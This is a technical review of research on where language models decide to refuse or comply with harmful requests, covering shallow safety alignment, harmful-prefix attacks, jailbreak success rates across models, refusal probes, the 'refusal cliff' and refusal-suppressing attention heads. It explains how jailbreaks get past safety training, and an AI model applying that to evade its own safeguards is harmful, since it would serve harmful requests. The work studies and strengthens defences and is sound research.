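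One example in the GUARD paper shows an entropy spike where there was no error. The 7-billion-parameter model correctly calculated that an atom would emit radiation with a wavelength of 4.49 cm. Without GUARD, it then questioned the result because atomic wavelengths are usually far shorter, and never gave an answer. GUARD detected high entropy just after the calculation and inserted "Wait,", after which the model confirmed its result.

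Ding and colleagues compared REWIND with a closer baseline, which repeatedly rewrites a solution from random points and uses the model's own probabilities to decide whether to keep each new version. REWIND does the same, but after every ten random rewrites it adds one that starts near the highest-entropy token. It steps back up to five tokens to the sharpest rise in entropy, then to a natural break in the text if one is nearby. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on competition problems was 72.6% with the baseline and 77.6% with REWIND. This suggests that the choice of position helps, although REWIND also gave the model an extra attempt after every ten.

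### What "wait" and "therefore" signal

Reasoning models often begin a new paragraph with a word that shows where the argument is going. *Oops, Wait* (Hwang, Heo and colleagues, 2026) measured the average probability of such words after blank lines. In a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, "wait" averaged 15.4% in correct solutions and 25.8% in wrong ones. "Alternatively" was also more likely in wrong solutions (9.0%, compared with 3.7% in correct ones), while "therefore" was less likely (1.6%, compared with 4.1%). QwQ, another 32-billion-parameter model, showed the same pattern for "alternatively" and "therefore".

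These averages compare solutions to different problems. A hard problem is likely to produce both more doubts and more wrong answers, so "wait" may largely be a sign of a hard problem. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) also found exceptions to the trend in its case studies of Qwen3-8B on competition problems, where "but", "alternatively" and "wait" could be more common in right solutions than in wrong ones.

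To test whether the words do any harm, Hwang and colleagues prevented the models from writing them. Blocking the words associated with wrong answers lowered the distilled model's accuracy from 81.0% to 77.3%, and QwQ's from 74.7% to 70.1%. Blocking the words associated with right answers lowered each model's accuracy by less than two points. So "wait" is common in failing solutions probably because the model is trying to repair them, as Qwen3-4B did in the competition solution that recovered from two cliffs.

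The meaning of "wait" also depends on its position. Hwang and colleagues stopped solutions at successive points, asked for an answer, and found where the probability of the correct one rose most. Before this jump, "wait" usually introduced a new idea or a correction, while after it the model was mostly checking an answer it had already reached. Locating the jump requires knowing the correct answer, so the word alone doesn't show which of these the model is doing.

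The effect of "wait" also varies with training. Hwang and colleagues compared the distilled model, trained on about 800,000 examples, with s1.1-32B, trained from the same base model on only about 1,000. Before the jump, s1.1-32B wrote about 1.5 times as many "waits" as the distilled model, but a large rise in the probability of the correct answer followed them only about a quarter as often.

These words may still help to choose among finished solutions. Hwang and colleagues sampled 32 solutions to each of 30 competition problems and discarded the 20% with the least favourable balance between the two groups of words. Compared with ordinary majority voting, QwQ solved two more problems this way, s1.1-32B solved one more, and the distilled model solved no more.

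## The balance between refusing and complying in the token probabilities

High entropy means that a model could easily have written something else, but it doesn't identify the alternatives. With refusals, the alternatives are easier to name because most refusals open with one of a few stock phrases. Researchers can therefore measure, at each token, how far the probabilities lean towards refusing or complying. Some compare a safety-trained model with its base model, the version before developers taught it to follow instructions and refuse. Others compare the scores of refusal words with those of compliance words.

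### How far safety training reaches into a response

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, made the comparison that much later work builds on. They took 330 harmful requests and had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo write a harmful answer to each. They then ran two safety-trained chat models, from the Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B families, and the corresponding base models over these answers. At each token k they computed the KL divergence

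D( P_chat(· | x, y_<k) ‖ P_base(· | x, y_<k) )

where x is the request and y_<k is the part of the harmful answer before token k. In both families, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. Before the answer begins, the chat model expects a refusal and the base model does not. Once several tokens of a harmful answer are in place, the two models predict similar continuations.

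The chat models also began most of their refusals with the same few words. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses to the harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the Gemma model began 96.7% with "I am unable". Such an opening was enough to make even the base models fairly safe. When Qi and colleagues made the Llama base model start with one of five refusal phrases, its share of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. For Gemma's base model, the share fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. Safety training can therefore achieve most of its effect by changing only the first few tokens.

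The weakness of this shortcut appears when something displaces the refusal. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave no harmful responses to the plain requests. When its response already contained the start of a harmful answer, the share rose quickly and then levelled off:

| Harmful tokens already in place | Harmful responses |
|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% |
| 10 | 51.5% |
| 20 | 56.1% |
| 40 | 57.0% |

Most of the rise comes within the first five tokens, where the divergence is also high. But even after 40 harmful tokens, 43% of the responses were not harmful, so the model's later predictions don't always follow the opening. Extra training that raised the divergence at later tokens also made this kind of attack much less successful, which suggests that the divergence reflects how well the model resists the attack.

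The divergence curve describes what a chat model would predict at token 20 if its refusal had already failed. Another model wrote the harmful answers, and the chat models would rarely have produced them, so the divergence does not show where any particular response was decided.

### Why the difference fades

Qi and colleagues suggest that ordinary training teaches a model little about later tokens. People who write example refusals don't begin them with half a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, a model that always refuses at once never writes the later part of a harmful answer, so training never penalizes what it would have written there.

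*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses the size of the training updates to explain why training on refusals changes the opening of a response and leaves the rest almost as it was. When a model trains on a refusal, the push on each correct token's score is 1 minus the probability the model already gives that token. If the base model gives the opening "I" a probability of 0.05, the push is 0.95. If it gives a later word 0.99, because the sentence is already clearly a refusal, the push is only 0.01.

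Their proof assumes that these later probabilities approach 1. In two Llama base models, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, but to levels that Lyu and colleagues describe as around 0.5. About half of the training signal would then remain, so this mechanism weakens training on later tokens without stopping it. They also found that a model can be diverted into a harmful answer well after a long refusal opening.

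Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, proves a related result, that the training signal concentrates on the positions that determine whether the output is harmful and vanishes after them. By this account, the first few tokens matter only because most chat models decide there whether to comply. *ShallowDefend* (2026) supports this with a model that assesses a conversation before deciding. The divergence between the model's safety-trained and unaligned versions was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision token and then faded. A peak in the divergence may therefore help to locate a decision, wherever training has put it.

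### What else the divergence picks up

Early divergence also appears outside safety training. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) used a symmetric variant of the KL divergence to compare models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. The difference was again largest near the beginning of the response, with a smaller rise near the end, where the model formats its answer. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) suggests that early tokens receive stronger updates because they influence all later predictions. This explanation would apply to any kind of training.

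Much of the divergence can also come from style. *EOPSA* (2026) categorized the tokens at which a model in training differed most from the safer version it was learning to imitate. Tokens related to risk, intent or a change of course made up 29.0% of these tokens and 48.3% of the total divergence. The rest came from function words and other tokens with no clear bearing on safety. One way to check whether divergence is related to safety is to repeat the measurement on ordinary requests. *SAVeR²* (2026) did this for a reasoning model and found high divergence throughout responses to safety-related requests, but very low divergence on general data.

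Base models are an imperfect reference too, because some already refuse. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that Olmo-3-7B-Base refused 56.3% of a set of unsafe requests presented as a dialogue. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, found refusal phrases in 17.2% of the Qwen3-8B base model's responses to harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. If a base model already refuses, a safety-trained model can refuse just as firmly while diverging little from it.

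A narrower measure avoids part of the problem with style. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares the log-probabilities that an unaligned model and a safety-trained one assign to only the tokens that a harmful answer actually contains. Between tokens 20 and 100, the log-probability was lower in the safety-trained model by an average of 3.3 with a baseline form of safety training and 9.0 with a deeper form. Assuming natural logarithms, even the baseline made these tokens about 27 times less likely on average, so "shallow" training differs from deeper training only in degree.

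*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) averaged the divergence from the base model over each whole response, using a half-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on another model's safety reasoning. Unsafe responses had a lower average divergence than safe ones, as we would expect if the trained model fails by reverting to the base model's behavior. But the average doesn't show where in a response the failure occurs.

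### The compliance–refusal margin

Park and colleagues don't need a base model. Their method, Temporal Logit Observability, uses a list of 26 refusal words and phrases, such as "Sorry", "I cannot" and "illegal", and a list of 21 that signal compliance, such as "Sure", "Here's" and "Step 1". They split both lists into tokens. At each step t, they average the ten highest logits among the compliance tokens and the ten highest among the refusal tokens. The compliance–refusal margin is the difference:

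S_t = (compliance average) − (refusal average)

The margin is positive when the compliance words have the higher average logit and negative when the refusal words do. In the four-word example from the start of this report, we can count "Sure" and "Here" as compliance words and "Sorry" as the only refusal word. For the plain request, the margin is (1.39 + 0.69)/2 − 2.08 = −1.04. The jailbreak probabilities correspond to logits of 2.08 for "Sure", 1.39 for "Here" and 0.69 for "Sorry", so the margin becomes +1.04. The margin changes sign even though the entropy is 1.75 bits in both cases.

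Subtracting one average from the other gives a margin that is unaffected by shifts common to all the scores. In a test on 11 of the study's 12 combinations of model and attack, the two averages rose and fell almost together, with a correlation of 0.979. The refusal average alone separated successful from failed attacks with an AUROC of 0.622, compared with 0.787 for the margin.

Park and colleagues summarise the margin in three ways:

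- The *pre-generation value*, S₀, is the margin at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything.
- The *generation mean*, S̄, is the average margin over the tokens of the response.
- The *first crossing*, t_cross, is the first step of the response at which the margin is negative.

The name "pre-generation" is slightly misleading, because S₀ is best understood as the balance at the first token. A model picks its first token from the scores at the end of the prompt, so S₀ should equal S₁. The published results agree with this. For each of the four models, S₀ and the margin at the first step predict success equally well, to within 0.001.

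The zero line also has no fixed meaning. The average S₀ was positive in all 12 combinations, including one with Mistral where it was 4.51 and 95% of the attacks failed. In a separate test on Llama, adding words to the compliance list raised the average generation mean from −1.44 to +0.52. The AUROC barely changed, from 0.971 to 0.964, so the margin still ranked the responses in much the same order. But the time of the first crossing depends on where zero lies, and so on which words are chosen.

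### Calibrated coordinates

To compare models and attacks, Park and colleagues rescale the averages. For each combination they also run harmless requests in the same attack format, then compute

(successful attacks − all harmful requests) / (harmless requests − all harmful requests)

where each term is an average of S₀ or of S̄. A value of 0 means that successful attacks look like the average harmful request under that attack, and 1 means that they look like harmless requests. Using S₀ gives the first coordinate and using S̄ gives the second. A large first coordinate suggests that the attack had already shifted the balance at the first token, and a large second one that the shift showed over the response as a whole.

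"All harmful requests" includes the successful attacks, so the numerator equals (1 − attack success rate) × (generation mean in successful attacks − generation mean in failed attacks). Suppose these two means are +1 and −1, and the mean for harmless requests is +2. The table shows what happens if only the success rate changes.

| Attack success rate | Average of all harmful requests | Coordinate |
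|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.6 | 1.6/2.6 = 0.62 |
| 50% | 0.0 | 1.0/2.0 = 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 0.4/1.4 = 0.29 |
| 95% | 0.9 | 0.1/1.1 = 0.09 |

Successful and failed attacks differ by the same amount in every row, but the coordinate still falls almost to zero. So a small coordinate for a very successful attack isn't evidence that the margin missed anything.

Park and colleagues go further and state that a coordinate's distance from zero can't exceed 1 minus the success rate. This limit is wrong because the denominator changes too. If the harmless requests in the example also averaged +1, the coordinate would be 1 in every row. In their own data, one coordinate reaches 3.80 at a success rate of 8.3%.

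### Twelve combinations of model and attack

The study covers four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and three families of jailbreak: manipulation over several conversation turns, an automatically optimised suffix, and a fixed template around the request. Each combination of model and jailbreak family has 60 harmful requests (720 in all) and 60 harmless ones in the same format. The models used greedy decoding, and Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, judged the responses. The last column gives the AUROC of the average margin over the first five tokens for separating successful attacks from failed ones.

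| Model | Attack | Success rate | First coordinate | Second coordinate | AUROC, first five tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Multi-turn | 5.0% | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.918 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Suffix | 8.3% | 1.01 | 3.80 | 0.964 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Template | 55.0% | 0.35 | 0.84 | 0.750 |
| Mistral-7B | Multi-turn | 5.0% | 0.49 | 0.79 | 0.708 |
| Mistral-7B | Suffix | 56.7% | 0.30 | −0.17 | 0.827 |
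| Mistral-7B | Template | 80.0% | −0.18 | 0.00 | 0.634 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Multi-turn | 40.0% | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.520 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Suffix | 76.7% | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.550 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Template | 58.3% | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.627 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Multi-turn | 18.3% | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.696 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Suffix | 33.3% | 0.27 | 0.79 | 0.693 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Template | 38.3% | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.719 |

Across all 720 harmful requests, the margin over the first five tokens predicts the outcome with an AUROC of 0.771 (95% confidence interval 0.737 to 0.804), and the time of the first crossing gives 0.784. The outcome is therefore partly predictable long before the response is complete. These pooled figures are somewhat inflated because the combinations differ in both their success rates and their typical margins. Within combinations, the average AUROC is 0.717 for the first five tokens and 0.679 for the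 first crossing. A simple keyword check for refusals scored 0.748 when pooled and 0.702 within combinations, so the margin adds little to it as a predictor but has the advantage of giving a value at every token.

When Mistral was given the same harmful question in two attack formats, the margin became negative at different points. In the multi-turn attack, it became negative at token 5 and the attack failed. In the template attack, it stayed positive until token 42, and the response crossed into refusal too late to stop the attack from succeeding. Across the study, the generation mean was positive in 92.3% of successful attacks and 49.7% of failed ones. A negative mean is therefore good evidence that an attack failed, but a positive mean is much weaker evidence that it succeeded.

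The coordinates distinguish some attacks that have similar success rates. Gemma complied with 38.3% of requests under the template and 33.3% under the suffix. At the first token, successful template attacks were 72% of the way from the average harmful request to a harmless one. Successful suffix attacks were only 27% of the way at the first token, but 79% when averaged over the response. Seven of the 12 combinations have coordinates that differ reliably from zero.

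The paper's most striking pair, Llama under the template and Mistral under the suffix, is less convincing. The two have nearly equal success rates but lie 1.01 apart, almost entirely because their second coordinates are 0.84 and −0.17. The published averages imply that in both cases successful attacks had a higher generation mean than the average harmful request, by 0.70 for Llama and 0.12 for Mistral. The second coordinates differ in sign because Mistral's harmless requests had a lower average margin than its harmful ones, which reverses the scale. Part of the distance therefore comes from the harmless requests used for comparison, not from how the attacks unfolded.

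The success labels add further uncertainty. Two of the researchers checked 240 responses, chosen to include many on which the automatic judges disagreed. They marked 108 as ambiguous or partly compliant, and Llama Guard agreed with them on 102 of the remaining 132. The pooled AUROC for the first five tokens rose to 0.820 with GPT-4o as the judge and fell to 0.752 with a third judge.

### Agreement with the refusal direction

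If the margin reflects a decision inside the model, it should correlate with how far the activations point along the refusal direction. Park and colleagues computed this direction for each model from a layer halfway through the network, and measured how far the activations pointed along it during the first few steps. A high margin means compliance, so the correlation should be negative, and it was in 10 of the 12 combinations.

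The agreement is strong only for Llama, where the correlations are between −0.70 and −0.79. For Mistral and Gemma they range from −0.14 to −0.46. Both exceptions are in Qwen, where the correlation is +0.33 for the multi-turn attack and +0.17 for the template.

The average position of Qwen's activations along the refusal direction separated successful from failed attacks with an AUROC of 0.728, compared with 0.551 for the generation mean. This suggests that the fixed word lists probably miss much of what distinguishes successful attacks in that model. The refusal direction is an imperfect standard too. Park and colleagues built it by comparing harmful with harmless requests, so it may partly reflect the topic.

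### Choosing the words

The method splits the listed phrases into tokens and ignores their order, so the digit in "Step 1" counts as evidence of compliance wherever it appears. Most listed words are also implausible in the middle of a sentence. In a test on Llama, only 6% to 11% of the listed tokens were among the 200 most probable at a typical step. However, Park and colleagues found that when the margin was negative, the highest refusal token was usually near the top of the ranking, so the margin's sign isn't just a comparison between unlikely words.

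They also tried learning the lists from responses. The learned refusal words included "sleep", "cooking" and "solar", because many of the responses without harmful content were on harmless topics. Such lists worked well on the attacks they were learned from, with an AUROC of about 0.93, but averaged only about 0.65 on other attacks or models.

Comparing a safety-trained model with its base model can produce a more relevant list of tokens. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) selects the tokens whose probability differs most between the two models when they respond to harmful questions. In *Beyond Token Positions*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) make a similar comparison, then discard tokens that are also common in responses to harmless coding tasks. One of their lists still includes general words such as "really" and "information" alongside "sorry", "unable" and "Refuse".

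### The first token, and the need for full scores

Calculating the margin requires the scores of all the listed tokens, but commercial services often report scores for only the 20 most probable tokens. When Park and colleagues simulated that limit, only 2% to 3% of the refusal tokens remained visible, and the correlation between the limited margin and the full one fell to about zero. With the top 200 tokens, the correlation was still only between 0.04 and 0.47.

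The top 20 token probabilities can be enough for the simpler task of detecting a refusal from the first token. In *Do Stop Me Now*, Kainan and Zychlinski (2025) recorded the probabilities of the first response token for about 3,000 chats, then classified each chat by the three most similar labelled chats. Using only the top 20 probabilities, they detected refusals with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 0.987 for GPT-4o and 0.995 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The method needs no word list, because the classifier learns which first tokens matter.

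Kainan and Zychlinski labelled all requests from a harmful collection as refusals, regardless of what the model wrote, and compared them with ordinary chats, greetings and thanks. Telling these two groups apart is much easier than predicting the outcome of a jailbreak. Their scores mostly show that plainly harmful requests produce responses with distinctive openings. Some harmless requests also landed near the refusals, such as a request to translate "the sentence below" when there was no sentence. The first token may therefore signal only that the model is about to say it can't help, whatever the reason.

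First-token measures also can't show which sampled responses to a prompt will comply. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) sampled 100 responses to a single jailbreak prompt from each of three models, and all three sometimes refused and sometimes complied. The scores before the first token, and therefore S₀, are identical for all 100 of a model's responses. Greedy decoding hides this limit because it gives only one response per prompt. In a separate test on Llama, Park and colleagues did sample ten responses per prompt. Differences between prompts accounted for over 90% of the variation in crossing time relative to length, so their timing results for that model don't depend much on chance.

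### Openings that sound like refusals

The oldest and simplest of these measures is to search the finished text for refusal phrases, as Arditi and colleagues did. But an apology can express sympathy rather than refusal. *sudoLLM* (2025) gives the example of a medical answer in which the model says it is sorry to hear about the user's discomfort and then offers advice.

The position of the phrase helps distinguish refusals from answers. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) manually checked 67 responses that a phrase list had flagged. All 54 that began with a listed phrase were refusals, but 4 of the 13 where the phrase came later were real answers. However, every confirmed refusal came from one model, Llama 3.1, and other models may use the same words differently. GPT-5 mini, as noted earlier, often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers.

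*WildGuard* (2024), a tool that classifies finished responses, labels this pattern "refusal then compliance" and does not count it as a refusal. It does count a response as a refusal if it answers part of a request and declines the rest. A margin measured over the first five tokens would probably register the early refusal in a "refusal then compliance" response, but could miss a later refusal in a partial answer.

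The absence of a refusal doesn't prove compliance either. When Olmo-3-7B-Base did not refuse an unsafe request, WildGuard classified only 62% of its responses as harmful. So a first crossing is best interpreted as a change in the balance of likely words, and someone still has to read the response to know what the model did.

### When writing order and position differ

All the models discussed so far write the first token of the response first, so an early decision can't be separated from an early position. Diffusion language models can separate the two. They start with a response made entirely of blanks, predict a token for every blank at each step, and keep only some of the predictions, so a word near the end can be written before the opening.

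Wang and colleagues studied two such models, LLaDA and Dream. Both most often predicted the words "sorry" and "can't" within the first 8% of steps and the first 8% of positions. To separate the effect of step from that of position, the researchers put a refusal sentence into the response before the first step and varied its position. LLaDA's base model normally gave harmful responses to 86% of harmful requests. This fell to 8% with the sentence at the very start and to 42% with it three quarters of the way through. Writing order therefore seems to matter separately from position, although a judge may also be more lenient towards a response that contains a refusal.

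In 98% of LLaDA's unsafe responses, a word from the refusal list was also the model's top prediction for at least one of the first 16 positions at some step. The model fixed such a word in place in only 4% of unsafe responses, compared with 98% of safe ones. The refusal signal lasted an average of 7 consecutive steps in unsafe responses and 21 in safe ones. One brief appearance at any of the 16 positions is enough to count, so the 98% figure for unsafe responses may overstate how close they came to refusals. The difference in duration is better evidence that the signal appeared and then faded, which is the first of the three histories that Park and colleagues describe.

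## Tracking refusal in a reasoning model's activations

The fading refusal signal in diffusion models has a counterpart in reasoning models. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, October 2025) reported that many models with poor safety records show signs of refusing a harmful request for most of the chain of thought, but these signs drop sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. The paper calls this the *refusal cliff*. If this is right, these models recognise harmful requests but lose the refusal at a small, predictable place. However, resampling one of the same models often places the decision to refuse or comply in the first sentence of the chain.

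### The refusal score

Yin and colleagues trained a probe on 256 examples of two kinds. In one kind, the model had refused a request from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. They counted a response as a refusal if a phrase such as "I'm sorry" appeared in its first 32 tokens. The other kind paired harmless requests from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations, with normal answers. For each example they ran the model over the prompt, the chain of thought and the fixed tokens that close the chain, and kept the last layer's activation at the final token. A logistic regression then learned to tell the two kinds apart:

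refusal score = σ(w·h + b),  where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the activation, w is a list of learned weights and b is a learned constant. The score is 0.88 when w·h + b is 2 and 0.12 when it is −2. The probe classified over 95% of held-out examples correctly. The batch size was also 256, so five passes over the data would be only about five updates of the weights. A score of 0.88 therefore need not mean an 88% chance of refusal.

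The researchers then applied the same weights at every position, from the first token of the prompt to the end of the reasoning. Because chains differ in length, they rescaled the positions to run from 0 to 100 before comparing them.

### Rise, plateau and fall

In the models that often comply with harmful requests, the score climbs gradually, levels off about as high as in safer models of the same family, and then falls abruptly at the closing tokens. These tokens, a marker that ends the reasoning and the line breaks around it, are nearly the same in every response. In safer models such as Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, the score falls little or not at all at the end, and may rise.

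Yin and colleagues examined two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 more closely, one based on Qwen (7 billion parameters) and one on Llama (8 billion). The fall was larger in deeper layers. When they cut the reasoning short and made the model answer at once, the fall was smaller and the model refused more often. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora found a similar effect of length. Three of their four main models tended to comply more with harmful requests the longer they reasoned, while GPT-OSS-20B complied less. But a shorter chain also gives the model less room to make excuses and plan the harmful answer, so the effect of length doesn't show that the closing tokens are the cause.

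Rescaling the positions also makes a drop at the end easier to see than one elsewhere, because it lines up the closing tokens of every chain and so keeps the drop sharp in the average. If the score dropped just as sharply at a different sentence in each chain, the average would show only a gentle slope. Yin and colleagues measure the gap between plateau and final score in single responses and use it to select training data, but the gap alone doesn't show when the score began to fall.

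### The attention heads behind the fall

An attention head is a part of a layer that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. The distilled Llama model has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, or 1,024 in all. Since the closing tokens hardly vary, Yin and colleagues reasoned that differences in the score at those tokens must come from the information the heads bring from earlier text.

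To find the heads responsible, they took the output of one head at the position of the fall, set the layer's other heads to zero, and calculated the vector that this head alone would add to the activation. They then fed that vector to the probe without the function σ:

contribution = w·Δh + b

A few heads, which the researchers call *refusal suppression heads*, had strongly negative contributions. The calculation includes only what a head adds directly to the activation, not any effect it has on the score by changing what later layers do.

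They therefore tested the heads by scaling their outputs to zero and letting the model respond. The two unmodified distilled models gave harmful responses to 31% and 32% of the requests in JailbreakBench, another standard collection. Removing 3% of the heads, which would be about 31 in the Llama model, brought the attack success rate below 10%. Removing 10% more than doubled the refusal score, but the researchers did not generate responses at that level because the text might have become incoherent.

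The lower attack success rate is good evidence that these heads affect compliance. The higher refusal score adds little evidence, because the researchers chose the heads using the same probe that produces the score. *When Thinking Backfires* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also links certain attention heads to misalignment that arises with stronger reasoning.

The result is weaker evidence of where the refusal is lost. The published formula scales a head's output at every position, including the prompt and the whole chain of thought. Removing the heads could therefore make the model write a different first sentence, and the closing tokens might play no special part. The count of harmful responses would also fall if the model started refusing everything or writing nonsense. Removing the same number of random heads and testing harmless requests would help rule this out. Yin and colleagues warn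 that removing heads can damage unrelated abilities, and that a model may partly compensate for the missing heads.

### Harmful topic or coming refusal

In the probe's training data, every refusal followed a harmful request and every normal answer followed a harmless one. The probe could therefore learn to detect a harmful topic, an upcoming refusal, or a mixture of the two.

At the end of the reasoning, the probe must be detecting more than the topic, because its score is low in models that go on to comply even though the request is still harmful. The researchers trained the probe at this position too, so the low final score is probably accurate.

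The plateau is harder to interpret, because the probe's training data included no activations from the middle of a chain. A high score there might mean only that the model is reasoning about a harmful topic. That would explain why Yin and colleagues found similar plateaus in safe and unsafe models, since both can recognise the topic. If so, an unsafe model may never have been about to refuse, and the score falls because the probe detects different things at different positions.

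In ordinary chat models, a probe's position can greatly affect its results. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained two probes to distinguish harmful from harmless requests, one at the last token of the request and the other at the last of the fixed tokens that follow it, just before the model starts to answer. Both probes worked almost perfectly on requests from the same collections as their training data, but they gave very different results on unfamiliar requests.

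| Requests flagged as harmful | Probe at end of request | Probe just before answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests from new collections | 27–51% | 97–99% |
| Harmless requests written to look harmful | 1–6% | 47–83% |

Chat models tend to refuse requests of the second kind. The probe just before the answer therefore behaves like a refusal predictor, even though it was trained only on labels of whether each request was harmful. The other probe tracks what the request asks for more closely, but misses many harmful requests.

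Cao and colleagues then trained the models further on harmless data, such as general instructions and mathematics problems, and applied the original probes to the 138 resulting models. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests had risen by at least 10 percentage points. At the end of the request, the original probes still separated harmful from harmless requests as well as before. Just before the answer, the 84 more compliant models kept a median of 38% of the original separation, compared with 87% in the others. This resembles the refusal cliff, since probes can still detect that the request is harmful, but the sign of refusal weakens just before the answer.

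The weakening also matched whether the models refused individual requests. On a scale where the original model's average harmless request is 0 and its average harmful one is 1, harmful requests that the further-trained models refused had a median position of 0.62 just before the answer, compared with 0.39 for those they answered. At the end of the request, the answered ones were still at 0.95. A low reading just before the answer can therefore be a sign that the model will comply, although Cao and colleagues leave open whether it causes the compliance or only accompanies it.

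They also ran two checks that the refusal cliff result needs. First, they trained a probe to detect whether a request was long or short, which is unrelated to harm. Just before the answer, this probe also lost much of its separation, keeping 58% in the more compliant models and 72% in the others, so some of the change at this position is unrelated to safety. Second, they trained a new harmfulness probe on each changed model. It kept 67% of the separation, compared with 38% for the original probe, so part of the apparent loss came from a change in how the activations carried the information. The equivalent checks for the refusal cliff would be to track request length through the chain of thought and to train a new refusal probe at each position.

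When Cao and colleagues tested the end-of-request probe on harmful and ordinary requests from new collections, its AUROC fell from nearly 1 to between 0.83 and 0.96, even in the original models. Part of its earlier success had come from differences between the collections. The refusal-cliff probe could have learned such differences too, because all its refusals came from AdvBench and all its normal answers came from UltraChat.

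A probe can also fail completely in a new context. In *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies when a model should join a conversation, a probe trained on three-line summaries did no better than chance on full conversations. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) withdrew an attempt to use a transferred probe to explain refusals of encoded prompts. The evidence for that probe was only correlational, whereas Arditi and colleagues chose their refusal direction by checking that changing it changed the model's behaviour.

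### A fall at the first token instead

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, measured refusal differently and found that it fell at the start of the chain of reasoning rather than the end. They studied three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, including the Qwen and Llama models from the refusal-cliff study. They took refusal directions from related chat models and scored each reasoning model by how far its activations pointed along them, averaged over all layers. While reading a harmful request, a reasoning model and its related chat model had fairly similar scores. At the first token of the response, the reasoning model's score dropped while the chat model's stayed high.

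Across 100 harmful requests, the gap between the two widened at this token by 189% for the Llama model, 100% for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and 20% for the 7-billion-parameter one. These percentages are relative to the average size of the scores just before and at the first token.

This drop may not reflect a decision to comply either. Most of the reasoning models' responses began with words such as "Okay" or "Alright", even when they ended in a refusal. In the deepest layers, refusal words ranked low at this position whether or not the model later refused. The Llama model's score also dropped on harmless requests. A reasoning model usually writes a filler word where a chat model begins its refusal, so this difference in format may explain part of the gap.

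Still, intervening at the first token can change the outcome. When Yang and colleagues added the refusal direction at that token only, the attack success rate on one set of harmful requests fell from 37% to 7% for the Llama model and from 49% to 15% for the smaller Qwen model. This doesn't show that an earlier refusal had failed there, because adding the direction might work at many other positions too.

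Ri and colleagues addressed the topic problem most directly by comparing refused and answered requests separately within the harmful and harmless groups. A probe on the activation at the first token of the chain predicted the final outcome with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.95 across four models. When they pooled the two groups, the AUROCs were 0.90 to 0.97, probably because the probe could then also use the topic. The first word itself barely predicted the outcome. Probes on the prompt were weak at most positions but improved sharply near its last tokens, so much of the signal was present by the end of the prompt.

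They also measured how far apart the refused and answered groups were at each point in the chain. The separation was high at the first token, low through the middle and high again at the end. They found this pattern in all nine models they tested, including the distilled Llama model. However, their measure divides the distance between the groups by the variation within each group. Most chains begin with similar words but differ more in the middle, where one may name a chemical and another may quote a law. This variation lowers the measured separation even if the activations still contain information about the outcome.

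The distilled Llama model appears in all four studies, and each gives it a different history:

| Study | What it measures | Pattern in the distilled Llama model |
|---|---|---|
| *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* | Score from a probe trained at the end of the chain | A plateau, then a fall at the closing tokens |
| Yang and colleagues | Position along refusal directions from a related chat model | A fall at the first token |
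| Ri and colleagues | Separation between refused and answered requests | High, then low, then high |
| Yamaguchi and colleagues | Outcomes of resampled continuations | Often settled after the first sentence |

The last pattern comes only from requests where the chain of reasoning mattered most, but the choice of requests can't explain all the differences between the first three patterns. Whether a refusal signal falls depends heavily on how researchers define it.

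### Why an early decision and a late fall can coexist

Unlike a probe score, which describes a single activation, a resampled outcome describes everything the model writes from that point on, including the closing tokens and the answer.

Suppose a probe gives a model a refusal score of 0.8 halfway through its reasoning, and certain attention heads always suppress the refusal at the closing tokens. If researchers resample from the halfway point, nearly every continuation will pass through those tokens and comply. The resampled refusal rate might be 5% both halfway through and after the closing tokens, while the probe score falls from 0.8 to 0.1. Resampling would therefore not show where the suppression happens.

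The point at which the model stops reasoning can vary, but once it begins the closing sequence, the remaining tokens are almost fixed. The closing tokens can therefore hardly change the resampled outcome, for the same reason that deterministic cliff tokens can't cause large drops. So an outcome that is predictable from the first sentence doesn't rule out a refusal cliff.

The same is true of the finding by Ri and colleagues that outcomes rarely change after the first 20% of the chain, because every answer they sampled still came after the transition from reasoning to answering. They also used resampling to test sentences where the chain switched between refusing and complying, and found that between 71% and 92% of these switches had no statistically significant effect on the final outcome.

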